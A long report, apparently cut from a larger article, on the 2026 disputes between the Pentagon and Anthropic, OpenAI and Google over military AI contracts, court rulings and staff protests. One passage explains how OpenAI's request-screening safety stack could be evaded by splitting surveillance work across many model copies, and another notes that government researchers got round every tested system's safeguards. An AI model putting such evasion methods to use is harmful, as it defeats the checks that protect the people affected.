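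Several investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them. One person briefed on the discussions called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". An investor could say this and still agree with both red lines. The complaint had some basis, because Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei after the designation, and Judge Lin later concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for arguing in public. A quieter chief executive might have avoided the worst of the punishment. But Anthropic has always treated public warnings about AI as part of its purpose, and its investors knew this when they bought their shares.

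Jassy declined to support Anthropic when the subject came up at a recent meeting with Hegseth, two people briefed on the conversation told Albergotti. Amazon had strong reasons to want Anthropic to prosper, since the start-up was a major investment and the largest user of its Trainium AI chips, but it also had government business to protect.

Other investors said nothing in public, but their silence did not necessarily mean disapproval. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence. The title of Albergotti's article therefore overstates its evidence. The article shows that prominent investors would not defend Anthropic openly, but Reuters's reporting suggests that many were helping it privately.

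Smaller investors spoke more freely. Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them split. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but said that America's adversaries were pursuing both with far fewer constraints. He was disappointed to see a national security matter argued in public. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company.

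Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic overall because the company had won "millions of supporters", even though it had lost contracts. He added that Amodei had done the right thing even if the company ended up worse off. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had published an essay in Italian supporting Amodei. He found it hard to fault Amodei's concern that a model's error could kill the wrong person. Another investor, who asked not to be named, remembered Amodei physically twisting as he described the dangers of AI at a fundraising dinner in 2023. That investor believed language models would never succeed unless people could trust them, and saw Anthropic's caution as part of what made it a good investment.

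The six people Mathews interviewed are too few to represent the roughly 270 investors Anthropic had besides the largest ones. Some had invested only indirectly, through vehicles that pool money for a single purchase, and one had recently sold. Anthropic also had many European backers and early investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both groups were probably more sympathetic to Amodei than a typical American fund.

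The investors who wanted a settlement were trying to protect Anthropic's sales to ordinary businesses from an angry government. None of the investors in these reports asked the company to seek more military revenue, as a fund might if it saw the Pentagon as the next big market. Russell, who was among Anthropic's critics, dismissed the lost work as "really just one contract".

The two kinds of pressure could still have led to the same contract. If the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses, Anthropic could end the dispute only by accepting that term, whatever an investor's motive for wanting it settled. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not appear to surrender without alienating a core group of employees and the many new customers who had been downloading Claude. Investors could only try to persuade him, since Anthropic's governance gave its largest outside shareholders no vote on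 such matters.

Technology companies found it easier to object as a group. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote that it was "concerned" by reports that the Pentagon might impose a supply-chain designation over a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic, so the council's members could oppose the punishment without defending Amodei's red lines or criticising Hegseth in their own names. They also had a direct interest, because the Pentagon might one day use the same power against them.

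Industry groups went further, with trade associations filing a brief on 22 April in Anthropic's Washington appeal (TechNet, 2026). In the San Francisco case, associations of government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment. A group called Values-Led Investors joined another brief on Anthropic's side, but the list of supporters in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) does not show whether any of these investors owned Anthropic shares.

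### How staff responded

Anthropic's employees appear to have supported the refusal, but the evidence is mostly indirect. No petition or resignation over it seems to have become public. Safety-minded staff had little reason to protest, because their chief executive had already refused the uses that employees at Google and OpenAI had worried about. Any employee who opposed all military work would have had more reason to protest, including Claude's reported role in the capture of Maduro, but none seems to have done so publicly.

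Amodei sent employees a long memo on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties, and The Information later published it. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement as "safety theater" and said the government disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had favoured AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. According to Mathews, he also said that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes". The memo may have reassured employees, but government lawyers later cited it as a reason not to trust the company. Judge Lin gave that argument little weight because nothing suggested that officials had seen the memo before making the designation.

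The investors' fear of alienating staff suggests that employees had influence without having to organise or threaten to leave. Many researchers presumably joined Anthropic because they shared its founders' views on safety, and if Amodei had given way, some of them could have left for a rival, the option Hirschman called "exit".

Anthropic's employees also had money at stake, as OpenAI's had in November 2023. Anthropic was letting them sell shares, and a long fight with the government could have lowered the price. That gave them some financial reason to want a settlement, but there is no sign that they pressed for one.

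Some of the most visible support for Anthropic came from employees of competing companies. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the San Francisco court that the government's actions would discourage the people who best understood the technology from debating its risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities, and staff at several companies had signed an open letter.

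### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge each designation separately because the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears cases under the newer law. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier, but they define the risk differently.

| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
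|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

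The courts ruled differently. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the older law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. According to MeriTalk, it reasoned that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a pause would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* Anthropic's wider argument that the case affected every contractor whose views the government disliked. So from April, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still exclude it.

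#### The August ruling in San Francisco

Relying heavily on officials' own words, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, praised Claude's performance and recorded no security concern until the dispute became public.

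Lin also found that the government's technical argument had failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the company cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but Lin thought that risk applied to many suppliers.

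The government's own rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. The record contained no explanation of why milder measures would not have worked. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

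Officials also had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential, and Michael had continued to seek a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, which the company was making available for cyber defence. Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she made clear that the Pentagon could choose another supplier whenever it liked.

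#### The September ruling in Washington

In case No. 26-1049, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly, holding that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without bad intent. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which can deny the Pentagon a function it wants. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's noble motives, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

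Anthropic said that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each of which Anthropic would shape. Katsas also thought Hegseth could make a clean break instead of investigating every possible use of Claude by every contractor. Any failure to give Anthropic earlier notice was harmless, because it had later received the Pentagon's reasons and asked Hegseth to reconsider. He refused on 3 June.

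On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges held that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as limited to deliberate, deceptive acts of subversion because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She added that the next supplier would know it could either agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Bot Mutiny gives a fuller summary of her opinion.

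Henderson's concern is practical, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat any of these companies as a possible risk, although the Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available. The majority's strongest reply is that a model's failure endangers soldiers equally whether the reason for it is malicious or principled. That may be true, but Anthropic had stated its limits in advance, and the Pentagon could have planned around them or bought something else.

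The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older, narrower law. Their accounts of why Hegseth acted are harder to reconcile. Lin attributed his action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term. Both courts relied on much the same memo by Michael, which mentions both the criticism and the refusal.

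#### The request for a rehearing

The designation under the 2018 law remained in force after the September ruling. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The investors who tried to calm the dispute in March had feared this reaction, which could drive away customers whom the designation did not legally cover. The technology trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calls the decision troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors.

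On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case again. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

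On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November with the designation still in place.

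## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and its retreat from consumer products, 2026

On 27 February 2026, a few hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Within two months, OpenAI had also decided to close its video app, Sora, and had lost several of the people behind its experimental projects. OpenAI gave up those projects mainly to sell coding tools and other software to businesses, although the timing can suggest a move from consumers to the military. Government work probably supplied less than 1 per cent of its revenue, based on the known figures.

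### A contract in three days

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, called Altman on Wednesday 25 February. OpenAI and the Pentagon drafted a rough framework within a day, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. Having a second supplier made it easier for Michael to take a hard line with Anthropic, whether or not Altman intended that. Altman said publicly that week that he shared Anthropic's red lines, so many people were surprised to learn that he had also been negotiating with the Pentagon.

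*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told a staff meeting on Friday afternoon that a potential agreement was emerging. The government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the layers of technical and human controls around a model, and would not force a model to do a task it refused. Speakers said that surveillance of foreigners had been the hardest question for management, but they accepted that security officers could not do their jobs without it. Altman announced the deal a few hours later, which left staff almost no time to influence the terms.

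OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it made the deal because it thought the US military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI laboratories. It also asked the department to offer every laboratory the same terms and objected to Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Altman conceded the next day that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026).

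### The red lines and the wording

OpenAI said the agreement protected three red lines. The company published only part of the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds some limits.

| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording announced in February | Change on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
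| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | None |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No such decisions where the same rules require a person's approval | None |

The clause on weapons is much narrower than the red line because it applies only where another rule requires human control. Understanding AI points out that US law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, although many people think it does. The main rule is a January 2023 Pentagon directive, which the department can revise. If the department stopped requiring human control of a weapon, the contract's prohibition might no longer cover that weapon.

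OpenAI says that this cannot happen because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". In the published text, the sentence on testing autonomous systems cites the 2023 directive by date, but the sentence on human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought the contract seemed to tie the department to current interpretations of surveillance law. On weapons, however, he wrote on X that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". He added that nobody could judge the limits without the full contract, which OpenAI says government rules forbid it to publish.

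The original surveillance clause had a different weakness. Data brokers sell location records from millions of phones, and under current law agencies can buy them without a warrant. Using AI to analyse these records was the kind of lawful use Amodei had warned about. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that this could amount to mass surveillance even though no law prohibited it (*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026).

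Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data at scale. She also said that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying it, though the contract barred mass domestic surveillance. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the first appears to be wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, had already bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant and had written that it did not believe it needed one.

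The government's view of what was illegal was also in some doubt. OpenAI said the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as unlawful and had no plans for it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* infers from Hegseth's statement about Anthropic that the department considered some such surveillance lawful. Otherwise, a supplier's ban on it would not have conflicted with a demand for any lawful use.

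### The March amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses to their agreement on 2 March. The first bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second states that the department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mulligan named the DIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

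These changes dealt with much of the criticism. Before the amendment, Mulligan had told a colleague that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most intelligence gathering. Jain had replied that this left a gap, since the DIA also works under Title 10, which governs the armed forces. The amendment closed that gap by excluding the DIA altogether. Bullock called the amendment a significant improvement on surveillance and noted that it did not address autonomous weapons or claim to do so.

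The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument. Agencies that intercept foreigners' messages often collect Americans' messages too, and officials may call that collection incidental. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden's leak showed that the government had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The government's lawyers had interpreted the law to allow this, and most of the laws named in OpenAI's contract were already in force by then.

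Protest from employees and the public probably helped produce the amendment, which followed three days of criticism. The Pentagon may have been willing to compromise anyway, since Michael was still exchanging draft wording with Amodei on 4 March. The Atlantic had reported that Anthropic's talks broke down largely over the analysis of bulk data on Americans. OpenAI therefore obtained, at least on paper, a limit close to one Anthropic had sought.

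### Leo Gao and the company's reply

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works on keeping powerful models in line with human intentions, wrote on X that the contract's guardrails were "not really operative except as window dressing". In his view, OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses and then made it appear that further restrictions applied.

Altman said Anthropic had seemed to want the contract to ban particular uses, while OpenAI was comfortable with references to existing law, as Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reports. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives more than a government answerable to Congress and voters. Mulligan argued that OpenAI had made the department write the relevant laws into the contract, which would protect against later changes.

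OpenAI's managers also thought that critics paid too much attention to the contract. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said that technology companies would always depend to some extent on how the department interpreted the terms. Mulligan said that usage policies were not "a guarantee of anything" on their own, and that Anthropic relied on them because it had already given the military models with some safeguards removed. OpenAI would keep its safeguards and run the models only in data centres, with software that checks each request and blocks those that cross a red line. Its engineers with security clearances would work alongside government staff.

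This is a serious answer to Gao, because a supplier that runs the system itself can notice misuse that a supplier with only a contract would never see. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude. Keeping the models off drones also makes them harder to build into a weapon, though software in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. According to Understanding AI, the weapons question is less urgent for now because the leading models are too large and slow to guide a drone.

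Surveillance is harder for the safety stack to detect. An agency could divide the work among thousands of copies of a model, with one matching phone numbers to addresses and another sorting card payments. Each request would look harmless, and each copy might have too little information to recognise the programme. An OpenAI engineer might work it out, but reporting a classified programme could end the engineer's career or lead to prosecution.

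Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* raises two more objections. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways round the safeguards of every AI system they tested, so the Pentagon could probably do the same. It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a request that is lawful. The company says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the department could reply that it paid for all lawful purposes. (The "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon proposed, and that OpenAI says it rejected, suggest that the department had thought about this problem.)

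Gao was largely right about the February wording, at least the part OpenAI published. Since the amendment, his description fits the weapons clause better than the surveillance clause. The technical safeguards may well matter more than either clause, but outsiders cannot check them.

### The staff meeting of 3 March

On Tuesday 3 March, employees had their first chance to question Altman about the signed agreement. He told them the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on where its technology worked, but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report NDTV republished as *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

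The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* gives a blunter version of Altman's remarks. He said an employee might think "the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad", but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Both accounts come from unnamed sources. In context, "you" seems to mean OpenAI as a supplier as much as the people in the room, so Altman was also describing a limit on his own power.

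Employees who spoke publicly wanted to know whether the red lines would hold and why the company had signed so quickly. Few had asked to approve individual strikes. Altman agreed that rushing had been a mistake. On the red lines, he said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That would make the safeguards depend on OpenAI keeping its lead over competitors.

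Staff opinion was mixed. Before the deal, many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. One employee told CNN that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, but many also saw a need to support the government in its competition with China. The same report, Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, mentions others who were annoyed to see Anthropic treated as heroic after years of little-noticed work with the Pentagon and Palantir. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think the deal "was worth it", and later that he was proud to work somewhere people could say such things.

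Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, asked for independent lawyers to examine the new wording. Other employees wanted the lawyers to read the whole contract and report to concerned staff. The proposal would have given employees a way to check the contract, but not a veto over it. OpenAI does not appear to have adopted it.

### Caitlin Kalinowski resigns

Caitlin Kalinowski announced her resignation from OpenAI on 7 March. She had joined in November 2024 from Meta, where she had led work on augmented-reality glasses. She wrote that "AI has an important role in national security" (Michigan Public, 2026), but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

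In a later post, quoted by The Next Web (2026), Kalinowski called the matter "a governance concern first and foremost" and said such questions were too important to rush. By then, Altman had admitted that OpenAI had rushed, and the amendment had tightened the surveillance clause. Her complaint about the process still applied, because OpenAI had announced the agreement before settling the limits.

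Many reports described Kalinowski as the head of robotics and consumer hardware. OpenAI disputed this in a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), saying she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division. According to the statement, Aditya Ramesh led that division and Peter Welinder headed consumer hardware. OpenAI had an interest in making her departure look less significant, but it named the people who held both posts. Either way, she was a senior manager who resigned and explained why in public, which in Hirschman's terms is exit used as voice.

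### How ChatGPT's users reacted

The most widely repeated number from the protest is a 295 per cent rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, as estimated by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. This means almost four times as many uninstalls on Saturday as on Friday. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

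The figure doesn't show what share of users left, because Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote only that uninstalls "rose nearly 300%", which readers could easily take to mean that a large share of users left. Sensor Tower found that downloads and daily use changed much less, though one-star reviews rose even more sharply.

| Measure | Change |
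|---|---|
| ChatGPT's US downloads | Down 13 per cent on Saturday and 5 per cent on Sunday, each against the day before |
| ChatGPT's daily users in the US | Down 13 per cent on Saturday, but only 2 per cent below the previous week |
| ChatGPT's daily users worldwide | Up 3 per cent on Monday 2 March |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775 per cent on Saturday |
| Claude's US downloads | Up 37 per cent on Friday and 51 per cent on Saturday |

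Part of Saturday's fall in use was probably because fewer people work at weekends. Anthropic's gain was clearer than OpenAI's loss. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Even then, ChatGPT's audience on phones was about 60 times as large as Claude's.

The protest could still have cost OpenAI more than the contract was worth. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so about 8,300 subscribers pay $2 million a year, the amount the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI in 2025. But most people use ChatGPT without paying, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those who removed the app had subscriptions.

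### "Side quests" and the end of Sora

About two weeks after the Pentagon agreement, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI planned to cut back on side projects. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff they could not miss the moment because they were "distracted by side quests". She wanted OpenAI to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. Anthropic had been winning business customers with its coding tools, which competed with OpenAI's Codex.

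On 24 March OpenAI said it would close Sora, less than six months after launching it as an app. Sora let people make short videos from written descriptions and share them in a feed like TikTok's. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, and chips running Sora could not be used for Codex or for training new models. The closure also ended Disney's plan to license its characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

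Three senior people announced on 17 April that they were leaving OpenAI. Bill Peebles had led Sora, Kevin Weil had been chief product officer before running a project on AI for science, and Srinivas Narayanan had worked on software for business customers. Peebles and Weil had run projects that the company was closing or breaking up. None is known to have blamed the Pentagon agreement. Weil was unlikely to object to it, since he had joined an Army Reserve unit of technology executives in 2025.

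At the same time, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors like revenue they can forecast, and business contracts are steadier than an app's popularity. They therefore had a reason to welcome the change, though according to the published accounts, Simo and other managers made it.

### Did the two changes belong together?

OpenAI said at the end of March that it was earning $2 billion a month. More than 40 per cent of this came from businesses, and the company expected business revenue to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published a separate figure for government revenue.

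Among known contracts, the 2025 Pentagon deal has a ceiling of $200 million, which would be about 0.8 per cent of $24 billion if the department spent it all in one year. The department had committed $2 million, less than 0.01 per cent of the $24 billion, and the procurement record showed no larger sum a month after the classified agreement. Civilian work also brought in little, because in 2025 OpenAI had offered federal agencies its business version of ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency.

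These figures leave out classified payments and sales through resellers such as Microsoft. But to supply even 5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, government would have had to pay $1.2 billion a year, six times the ceiling. Pentagon sales could not have replaced a consumer business of that size.

Investors also did not wait for the Pentagon agreement before committing to OpenAI. The company announced a $110 billion funding round on 27 February, the same day as the agreement, and anyone investing on that scale must have decided before Michael's call to Altman two days earlier. Investors may have valued a good relationship with the government for other reasons, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

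The Pentagon agreement and the retreat from consumer products may be indirectly connected. Closing Sora freed some engineers and chips for other work, including classified work, and larger military orders may follow. But Simo's reported remarks to staff concerned business productivity, and OpenAI kept ChatGPT, its main consumer product, and a division developing consumer hardware. The company was moving towards business customers and adding a small line of government work. If the move towards business customers goes far enough, it may count as a pivot in the strict sense, with businesses rather than the Pentagon as the new main customers.

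### How employees made Greg Brockman back down

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published by the news site Semafor in October, describes a dispute over Greg Brockman's political donations, not the Pentagon agreement. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). According to the group, the couple had promised another $25 million for 2026.

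Leading the Future supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centres. Brockman said that the donation was personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation.

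On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a forthcoming blog post on the company's politics. The published post said that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how the group kept reflecting on OpenAI. He wrote that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The message became public only on 30 September, when The New York Times reported it.

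It may be a little strong to say that employees forced Brockman's decision. The super PAC had expected his second payment by the end of March, so he was already late when he wrote to staff. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending. Still, his message said that the distraction to colleagues troubled him, and it is hard to see why he would have written it without their complaints. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which also credited the decision to pressure from inside and outside the company.

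Brockman could give in without much harm to OpenAI. The donation was his own money, and stopping it broke no contract and offended no customer. Leading the Future also did not badly need the money, since it had received $50 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Withdrawing from the Pentagon agreement, however, would have meant breaking a commitment to a government that had just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms.

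### Dan Driscoll joins

OpenAI continued to build up its defence business. On 2 November it announced that Dan Driscoll, who had been secretary of the Army until September, would become its senior counselor for national security modernization, a post it created for him. He would advise on the use of AI in national and cyber security, particularly by American allies, and help the company's teams understand what security institutions need.

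Driscoll had left the Pentagon after 18 months, following widely reported tensions with Hegseth over promotions and Army modernisation. He was an odd choice if OpenAI mainly wanted Hegseth's favour. But he knew how the Army buys technology, and he had dealt with European governments while trying to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who saw Driscoll's appointment as part of a trend of hiring senior officials to strengthen business with government, and thought it could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. As Army Secretary, Driscoll had pushed for the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that helps companies such as OpenAI. He may simply have believed this was better for soldiers,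 and there is no evidence that he favoured OpenAI.

The article's title describes OpenAI as "pivoting resources to defense projects", but one appointment is not enough to show that. The appointment does fit a pattern of recruiting people with defense experience. Mulligan, who helped negotiate the February agreement, had been chief of staff to an earlier secretary of the Army, and the retired general Paul Nakasone had sat on OpenAI's board since 2024.

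## Google's classified contract and the protest that did not stop it, 2026

Google signed an agreement for classified work at the end of April 2026, two months after OpenAI made a similar one. OpenAI's employees had learned of their company's agreement only hours before Sam Altman announced it, but the two-month gap gave Google's employees time to campaign against theirs. Google staff had won a similar dispute in 2018, when the company gave up Project Maven, but this time management went ahead with the contract and defended it.

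### The February letters

On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had written to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. They wanted Google to adopt Anthropic's red lines and bar the use of Gemini models for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organised the letter. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but would be badly hurt by losing a few people who were very hard to replace. Dean, who jointly led the work on Gemini, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

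A second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", addressed the leaders of both Google and OpenAI. It accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and argued that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. Each company might have preferred that all of them refuse. But a company that expected its rival to accept would lose the work by refusing, and the Pentagon would get AI anyway. Each company could learn from the signatures what some of the other's staff thought, but not what its managers would do. OpenAI announced its agreement the next day.

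| Date in 2026 | Letter | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | To Jeff Dean | More than 100, rising to about 250 within a day or two |
| 26 February | "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 160 from Google and 40 from OpenAI |
| 28 February | "We Will Not Be Divided" | 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI |
| 10 March | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 900 in all |
| 27 April | To Sundar Pichai, against classified work | More than 580, soon passing 600 |
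| Early May | To Sundar Pichai, against classified work | About 1,000 |

The first count for the joint letter comes from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the second from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) and the third from Fortune (2026). Many people probably signed more than one letter, so the totals cannot be added together. The 573 Google signatories were about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its 93 signatories were more than 0.9 per cent of its staff.

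### Turner's attempt to change the terms

In March, Dean went further than any other Google executive by signing a court brief in which employees of rival companies supported Anthropic. According to a New York Times report of 18 March, quoted by Turner, some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The brief added to their concern, and some Trump administration officials feared that Google "could bow out again".

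The 2018 protest therefore still had some effect on the Pentagon eight years later. But a customer that distrusts a supplier can also ask for a contract that gives the supplier less say, and the Pentagon later got such a contract from Google.

Turner meanwhile used his holidays to write 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. They would have allowed uses such as missile defence, but not targeting without human control or the profiling of people not individually under suspicion. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. To make this acceptable to the business side, he gave Google's cloud division two of the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. Management could have overruled the body, but all AI employees would have learned of it from a yearly report.

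Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Members of their teams seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the contract before Turner received an answer.

Senior managers had spent March assuring Turner that Google would never accept a contract allowing all lawful uses. Turner has given the only detailed account of these conversations, and he concedes that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. The managers may also have believed what they told him and had no part in the final decision.

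### What Google agreed to

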